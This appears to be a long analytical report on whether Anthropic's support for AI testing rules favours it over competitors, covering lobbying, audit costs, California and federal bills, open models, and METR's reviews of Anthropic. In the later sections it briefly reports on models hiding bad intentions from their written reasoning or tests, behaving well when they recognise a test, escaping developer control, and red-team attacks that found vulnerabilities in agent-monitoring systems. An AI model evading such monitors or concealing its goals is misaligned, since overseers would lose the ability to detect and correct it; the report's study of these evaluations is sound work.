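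Investors on the other side spend more openly. The super PAC Leading the Future alone has collected over $140 million, a good deal more than Meta spends on lobbying. Announcing the money can have an effect by itself. One expert told Wei and colleagues that when Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund candidates who shared its views, many elected officials took the promise as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Anthropic has also put money into elections, announcing in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI rules.

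Outside help with drafting is common too. The Daily Herald described a supper club of technology investors and executives, later funded by Peter Thiel's venture firm, that helped to draft and promote the law forcing the sale of TikTok. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who had large investments in AI companies, indirectly paid some staff in Biden's science office. These cases don't excuse RAND, but they make its behaviour look less like a special arrangement for Anthropic.

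### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* is one of the few systematic studies of industry influence on AI rules. In January and February 2024, the lead author, Kevin Wei, interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, but three were from the European Union and one was from Britain. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Wei and colleagues defined 15 ways an industry can influence policy, and Wei asked which mattered in AI.

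| Route of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems get discussed | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence through university research | 10 |
| Information management, or choosing what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status, or officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

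Only three interviews touched on companies using AI rules against competitors, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of. One expert thought the idea of barriers to entry did not apply when training a model costs a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks, suggesting that large firms may want to turn their existing practices into law so that rivals have to spend money to match them. None of the interviewees thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak believed bank regulators had with banks. Some doubted whether AI auditors were independent, and one pointed out that auditors and companies go to the same events.

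The study has an awkward connection to the RAND case. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center did the work, using gifts from donors it did not name, and Cruz's letter identifies Alstott as that centre's director in September 2023. Wei and colleagues stated the affiliation and funding openly, and nothing in their method looks designed to protect RAND. But they chose to study only companies' influence, noting that other interests can shape policy in different ways, so their questions largely leave out foundations that pay for experts. The interviews therefore cast some doubt on Sacks's account of what companies want, but almost none on Politico's account of what donors do.

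Researchers without that connection have also studied corporate influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The paper's evidence depends on what journalists chose to report, and it too is about companies.

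### Why access is easier to show than effect

In a few weeks, a reporter can document most of the access that donor-funded people had to officials, because fellowships are listed on websites, grants in tax filings and witnesses in hearing transcripts. Showing that this access changed a rule is harder, because it requires knowing what the rule would have said otherwise, and people rarely write that down. An official who takes advice from RAND may have asked for it because he had already decided what he wanted, or several groups may have sent him the same paragraph.

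Influence is easier to judge for the abandoned 2026 order than for the 2023 order. Trump alone made the 2026 decision, at an identifiable moment after particular people spoke to him, though he may have had other reasons. The 2023 order was very long, and many officials worked on it.

RAND has drafts that would be better evidence of its role. Comparing them with the signed text and earlier White House versions would show which sentences came from RAND and which of its sentences officials rejected. In his letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail. The White House copies are presidential records, which the public can generally request five years after a president leaves office, in this case from January 2030. The law lets a former president keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years.

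## Which companies gain from the rules Anthropic supports?

Anthropic could gain from a testing rule even if nobody connected with its investors had helped to write it. A rule weighs differently on companies according to their size and the way they release their models. It can help a company that it binds in four ways:

- Audits and safety reports cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, so they take a larger share of a small company's income. Economists call this a fixed cost.
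- A law that applies only above a certain size spares the smallest companies, but it may catch the ones that are just big enough to challenge the leaders.
- Some duties are harder to meet for a developer that publishes its models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and switch it off. Nobody can do that with an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.
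- A company that has passed an official test may be harder to sue, especially if the law contains a "safe harbour", meaning protection from liability for anyone who complies.

### What an audit would cost

Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million and the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The price is invented, but the exemption resembles the one in California's SB 53.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Audit at $5 million, as a share of revenue | Audit at $200 million, as a share of revenue |
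|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 0 (exempt) | 0 (exempt) |
| Company at the threshold | $500 million | 1% | 40% |
| Mid-sized challenger | $2 billion | 0.25% | 10% |
| Leader on Anthropic's scale | $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.3% |

Without the exemption, the start-up would pay 10 per cent of its revenue, so the exemption answers most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Mid-sized companies are at a disadvantage. As a share of revenue, the $2 billion challenger pays about 32 times as much as the leader, and the company at the threshold pays 130 times as much.

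A $5 million audit, though, is too cheap to protect established companies from competitors, because a company that trains models large enough to fall under these laws has usually spent far more than that on computing.

The last column uses a real price. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That presumably buys much more than a legal audit would require. But if a regulator came to see spending on that scale as normal, most mid-sized competitors would have to drop out, while a leading company would lose little more than a day's revenue.

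A threshold also affects companies that haven't reached it. A company with $495 million in revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin would need about $50 million in extra sales to cover a $5 million audit. Some companies might delay their growth. Others might sell themselves to a larger firm that already employs auditors, which would leave the leaders with fewer rivals.

The large firms' advantage also depends on who pays the auditor. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government funding or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator would rely on a single client. If companies paid into such a fund in proportion to their revenue, the audit would no longer be a fixed cost and the advantage would disappear. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October instead let each developer pay its own evaluator.

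### California, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of policing their plans beforehand, and it objected to a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted much of this. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

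Anthropic's requests lowered the bill's costs for every company it covered, including Anthropic, without raising costs for smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be surprising if it would have sheltered them from competition. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because the exemption that protected small developers limited the bill to the largest models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security.

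Amodei later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because a fixed list of safety requirements can direct 95 per cent of a company's compliance work to things that turn out to matter very little. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, which it could at least revise. The argument is sensible, though most companies facing a new law would make it.

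SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, these companies must publish their safety policies, disclose their risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially with the state and protect whistleblowers. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report incidents, so Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he cited it against Sacks.

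Anthropic already did most of this voluntarily, so the law required little new from it. The same is probably true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Amodei argued for a national version in June 2025, he said that both had adopted policies like Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that legislation was needed because companies might lose their reasons to publish this information as models grew more powerful. A sceptic could rightly say that the law forces Anthropic's competitors to keep up a practice that Anthropic chose for itself, but the public still gets the information.

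Anthropic also says it advocated for New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The European rules come closest to what the critics describe. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue, so a mid-sized European developer can be put in the same category as Google.

In September 2026 California went beyond disclosure rules and enacted laws on outside auditing, again with Anthropic's backing. Fixed costs matter most in audits, because the auditor's fee does not shrink with the client's revenue. But within weeks Anthropic was showing Congress a bill that would override state rules on audits.

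### Anthropic's three federal proposals

In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress to require covered developers to publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety plans, and hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would publish its own opinion of the risk report. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue, so they would not be a fixed cost.

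Politico obtained the draft bill in October, and on 30 November Amodei published his five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for mandatory risk assessments before training, internal use and release; mandatory testing; evaluators embedded at every frontier company; a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor; and safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable. The three texts differ in ways that determine which companies gain.

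| Subject | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that train models with over 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Uses 10^25 operations to define a frontier model, according to Sacks | Those with models at or near the frontier; no figure |
| Testers | Independent evaluators, perhaps with licences, pooled funding and random assignment | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developers may pay | Government agencies or third parties with a government licence |
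| Power to stop a model | Several options, from fines to a ban on new releases | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to act against an imminent catastrophe | An agency may block training, internal use or release, with or without an imminent danger |
| State laws | Congress may override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |
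| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | State common law on liability remains | Compliance gives no protection |

The October draft is the weakest of the three. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, correctly said the figures came from California law. But California uses them to define which dangers a company must study and report, while the draft used them to limit when the government may step in. Mowshowitz noted that the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, would not have met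 the draft's threshold.

The draft was stronger in some places. It let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as the model's release, and it required developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems.

Preemption helps only the companies that state laws cover, so a start-up exempt from SB 53 would gain nothing if Congress overrode that law. A large developer would avoid filing several sets of reports and, under the draft, would face a weaker regulator. OpenAI, Google and Meta would gain as much as Anthropic. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, observed that the draft was weaker than the June framework, so by Anthropic's own rule it should not have overridden state law. Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted preemption to be "scalpel-like" and would revise the text, but that some members of Congress would not vote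 for a bill that left the states unrestrained. The rival FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would also override state law.

The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought it "kind of wild" that the draft bill did not require auditors to have a government licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would also keep audits cheap, so the bill that most angered safety advocates would have done little to keep out smaller rivals.

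### Where to set the threshold

Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic had supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks replied on X, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" (Freedom Bunker, 2026). According to the argument that followed, reproduced in Hot Air (2026), the draft bill set its threshold at 10^25 operations, but today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and even California and New York set a higher threshold of 10^26. On this view, Anthropic calls a rule "frontier-only" when it would reach companies far behind the frontier.

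Sacks is right that 10^25 is a low computing threshold, and many well-funded start-ups could probably afford a training run of that size. But he left out the June framework's second test, which requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A start-up that meets neither is exempt however much computing it uses. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, attributes the revenue or spending test to the framework and doesn't say that the bill repeats it. If the bill had dropped the test, Sacks would have had a strong case.

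Even with the money test, the lower computing threshold in Anthropic's framework matters to mid-sized companies. A company that earns $600 million from an AI product and trains its own model using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would be covered by the framework but fall entirely outside SB 53. The framework's spending test could also cover a laboratory with rich backers and no sales.

The exemptions are not permanent either. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices, so more companies would exceed it every year without any change in the law. The framework also asks an agency to review the criteria annually. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reports that an early objection to the FRONTIER Act was that the regulator could change its thresholds. An agency might extend the rules to smaller firms because cheap models had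 become dangerous or because leading companies had persuaded it to, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which.

### The waiting period and embedded evaluators

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a developer would at first have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model, and that the agency in charge could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security work.

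A rule that makes companies wait is the clearest case of one that holds back the leaders, because a company loses more by waiting if it has handed more of its research over to AI. The losses would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while a challenger that still relied on human researchers would lose almost nothing.

A rule that delays only models that advance the frontier could still help Anthropic if Anthropic were behind, because the leading company would lose time while the others caught up. Some readers of Amodei's essay accused him of wanting that. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. By Google's account, the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But a lead of a few months changes hands often, and a law that helps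 the runner-up this winter may cause the same company to lose its lead next year.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a similar argument about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepted them voluntarily and then asked governments to impose them on everybody, which the newspaper calls a classic way of raising rivals' costs. But such a rule would mostly remove a disadvantage Anthropic had accepted on its own. Anthropic would gain only if it could comply more cheaply than its competitors, which seems likely for a year or so because it has already begun to work out the practical details. Its advantage over OpenAI would be slight, because Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

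### Lawsuits

Erick Erickson's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) proposed liability as a test of Amodei's sincerity. Liability, he wrote, grows with the harm a product does, unlike the cost of an audit, and Amodei's September essay did not mention it. The June framework had already ruled out a safe harbour. In the November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei answered Erickson directly, writing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that a company should not escape a lawsuit simply because it had complied.

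Audited companies would keep a smaller advantage. Amodei wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence. A company with favourable audits would find it easier to persuade a jury that it had been careful than a company that nobody had examined. This could work against start-ups, because their exemption would leave them without audits.

### Open models

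In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials in Washington began discussing sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta organised a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 in two weeks. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic never did.

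Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" on open models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he refused to sign the letter because he disagreed with its claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and mandatory testing of both open and closed models. AI Central points out that all three proposals suit a company that sells access to closed models.

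The same test can be harder for an open model to pass. Under the June framework, an agency may act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Anthropic can offer filters and monitoring as safeguards. Users of an open model can remove its filters, and its developer can't see what they do with it. One of the framework's remedies, restricting the use of a model after release, is impossible once people have their own copies. If open models really are more dangerous, the law would reflect a real difference in risk, and Anthropic would still profit from it, as established drug companies profit from trials that also keep bad medicines off the market.

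Erickson thought Meta was the most exposed competitor because its open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. He noted that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could pay for any number of audits. The threat to Meta comes from what the test would measure rather than the cost of audits.

Restrictions on open models could also affect start-ups. Two days before the large companies' letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, many of which build products on foreign open models because they cost much less. Hot Air puts the difference at up to 30 times. These start-ups would never have to undergo an audit, but if testing or sanctions removed the cheap models from the American market, they would have to buy from companies like Anthropic. The cost example above leaves this out because it counts only compliance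 costs.

The size of the effect would depend on enforcement. If American companies could still download an untested Chinese model, the testing law would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors, which would be bad for Anthropic. If Congress banned American cloud companies from hosting untested models, Anthropic would gain a good deal. Amodei has asked for testing before release but has said less about what should happen to a model whose developer ignores the law. Mowshowitz argues that critics want an impossible law, one that deals with catastrophic risks and also lets anyone publish any open model. He complains that they object even to bills that in practice restrict only closed developers.

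### Chip exports

Anthropic has long asked Washington to limit sales of advanced chips to China. By November Amodei was backing three bills on the subject, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. Wilcox calls such limits an attempt to disadvantage competitors. The limits slow down Chinese laboratories, including those that publish the cheap models. They may also leave more chips for American buyers, and Anthropic is one of the largest.

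Every American developer would share these gains, so all of them have reason to support export controls. OpenAI has stopped supporting them, according to Mowshowitz, perhaps to keep chipmakers happy. Anthropic also has reasons to keep chipmakers happy, but it has kept asking for the controls.

### Do frontier-only rules burden the leaders?

In 2023 Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put special costs on the richest companies and help everyone else. For the rules Anthropic has supported, he was mostly right about start-ups as developers, because they are exempt from the main duties and the waiting period would give them time to catch up. His argument holds less well for companies between the start-ups and the leaders, which he didn't discuss. Calling the costs special is also misleading, since $5 million a year is less than 0.01 per cent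 of a leader's revenue.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, gave the critics' reply after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argued that rules for frontier laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let those laboratories write the rules and shut out competitors. He added that Amodei had written pages on controlling AI and nothing on controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Lawyers give a leading laboratory an advantage only over companies that the rules also cover, so that part of his argument applies only to mid-sized rivals. His argument about who writes the rules is stronger, because an agency would set the details that matter most to a challenger, such as the price of an approved audit or next year's threshold, after Congress had finished.

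Anthropic is preparing to take part in that process. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In California it has also spent at least $90,000 in the past year to promote policies that favour data centres. The data centre spending is ordinary commercial lobbying for something other than safety.

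The advantage large companies have in meeting fixed costs does not depend on effective altruist donors. Google and Meta are far more profitable than Anthropic, which Erickson says lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, so they could bear those costs at least as easily. If testing rules were a good way to keep competitors out, Google and Meta should have been the first to ask for them. Meta instead put $65 million into the midterm elections to oppose regulation, though it later took back $25 million.

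Some critics think the rules are far too lenient on every company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Bernie Sanders that would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If Congress passed it, Anthropic would lose more than almost any other company, so here its preference for moderate rules matches its business interest.

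### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

Anthropic has repeatedly lost favour with the Trump administration because of its stance. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that an Anthropic adviser had argued against a deal to send American AI technology to the Gulf states, while most technology executives were courting the White House. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. That dispute was about military uses of Claude, so it has little bearing on testing rules, but a company that wanted above all to capture regulators would have avoided it.

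Four months later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. That same month Amodei was asking Congress to give the government a formal power to block models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

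In November, though no law required it, Anthropic also put off training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, and held back new frontier releases. It had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others. One critic suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, but outsiders can't check when the model would otherwise have been ready.

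Every frontier developer would welcome one clause of the October draft, but Anthropic had the most reason to want it, because it had already lost nearly three weeks of sales to an unexplained suspension order in June. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model, and that no other department or official could have suspended one. Cimino said that the bill would leave export controls in place, so it might not have prevented the June suspension.

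## Do the testers go easy on Anthropic?

METR relies on Anthropic for access, but a tester can still harshly criticize a company it depends on. The most direct evidence of whether METR goes easy on Anthropic is what it has published about Claude, along with what Anthropic let it see and publish. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It has also tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and spent eleven weeks measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research.

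### Three reviews that accepted Anthropic's conclusion

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of a report that its safety policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR's staff had thanked in some of their early work, was one of its four authors. This tie is more recent than the group house and has more to do with METR's work.

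According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team began reading the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It then wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That person's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers, which is reassuring, but one interview is a weak check.

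METR learned more by asking for details in writing. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not verify some of the company's claims, including its estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

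METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised Anthropic for overconfidence, especially about whether a model might behave well because it recognised a test. It thought Anthropic's redactions were small and justified. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read the review before publication, and METR says the company changed nothing. An earlier draft had six significant objections and the final one had three, which METR attributes partly to corrections by Anthropic. For its next two reviews, METR published an early and a late version so readers could see which objections the company had answered.

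In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the five passages it was redacting from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR again agreed that the risk was very low. But it marked itself "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also dropped two objections and downgraded another because of what Anthropic told it in private, so readers have to trust that those answers were good.

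METR was harshest in May, when it criticized the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) called the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

The most important question in the survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so sixteen such answers could mean a chance of 1 per cent or 45 per cent. Five employees at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. It then wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from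 automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review that assumed the correction, but told readers to rely on the original, which was harsher.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, as it had in the two earlier reviews. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. This reasoning is sensible for a model already on sale, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model, which is when a risk assessment is most useful.

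Anthropic could have blocked publication of the March and May reviews. METR said Anthropic had this power because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future checks before publication to cover only redactions. A veto makes it harder to draw conclusions from the published record, because a company could let mild reviews through and suppress the others. But Anthropic had agreed that METR could say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. Anthropic let the May review through without redactions.

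### Incidents and embedded staff

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's eight-week investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents is separate from the findings METR published on 5 November. Those findings therefore don't show whether Anthropic described the incidents accurately. The investigation can be judged against a document METR published on 28 July, which gave its view of what a thorough outside inquiry into such incidents should answer, what access it would need and how it should share the findings. If METR settled for much less at Anthropic than it had recommended in July, that would be a sign of favour or weakness.

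The access terms of October 2026 were better for METR than those of the reviews. They cover the six METR researchers who work with Anthropic's equipment. They also let METR publish without prior approval, subject to listed redactions, which removes the veto METR had objected to in the spring. METR had said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that it did not yet have any. The October terms provide much of this, but their value depends on how long the list of redactions turns out to be in practice.

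### The November assessment

METR's largest piece of work on Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, its access included test scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing the company used in training, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The two organizations agreed beforehand to leave particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

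Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's team, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on its work. METR believed nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration, so it would have been foolish to do without them. But a tester who learns to read the evidence with help from the company's own analysts is exposed to the kind of influence that Kwak described among bank regulators, and it would be surprising if that influence had no effect on METR.

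According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Employees had reported in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR called very weak evidence. METR also warned that its main index might exaggerate progress, since it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

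Anthropic had published lower figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. The technical document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's equivalent estimate was 1.9, and METR said the difference came from including newer, unreleased models.

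METR's contradiction of Anthropic's August statement is smaller than the word "twice" suggests, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The true multiple is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI in the earlier period.

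The finding does bear out an objection METR made in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Claude could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI might speed up research dramatically while people still directed it, and by October METR thought something like that was happening.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the key evidence before publication. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing parts, which they did. METR complained that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR's own team had disagreed about some of the evidence, according to an Associated Press report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and readers can't see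 enough of that evidence to take a side.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since anyone who shares METR's worry about acceleration should not want those details to spread. But a company that cared only about its commercial secrets would have redacted much the same passages, so the redactions are no evidence of which reason mattered more. McCandlish also said that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions. That seems to be true, but METR may still have had very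 little freedom to show how it reached them.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The closest comparison between Anthropic and a competitor comes from two red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found several. The published summaries are about equally severe. Even if OpenAI's list of vulnerabilities were longer, that might only be because it had two attackers instead of one, or because attackers had improved in the seven months between the exercises.

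METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's announcements, all four could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR also wrote a private report for each company. Those four reports would be the best evidence of whether it treats Anthropic gently, because METR wrote them in the same period and on the same questions. METR had said in November 2025 that it planned to combine its findings on each company into a public assessment of the whole industry, which is of limited use for comparing the companies.

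For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI answered an assurance checklist like the one METR later gave Anthropic. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence in its results. Lucas Sato, answering readers' questions about the evaluation on LessWrong, said METR had left out some details and exact wording from the checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. The omissions did not affect the conclusions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers at all, so Anthropic got slightly more protection than OpenAI on this point.

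| METR's work | Company | What readers did not see | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI | Some checklist details, long extracts of reasoning, background to an interim report | None |
| Pilot risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic | Checklist answers and small technical passages | A few details about how the models differed mattered |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic | Five passages and some private answers | Small |
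| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic | Internal documents and the full survey | METR relied on outside evidence instead |
| Joint report, May 2026 | All four | Private company reports and some evidence | None that was important, except where METR noted it |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Large |

The November redactions stand out, but they do not show that METR gives Anthropic special treatment. The question was more sensitive than the earlier ones, and the report covered only Anthropic, so nobody knows how much OpenAI would have removed from a similar report about itself.

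A supporter of Sacks could cite METR's response to the Hugging Face attack as evidence that it goes easy on Anthropic. METR published an investigation of OpenAI's agents on 26 August, and on 30 September its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident. METR has publicized Anthropic's incidents less. But the attack was unusually serious, and Painter's testimony also covered patterns across the industry.

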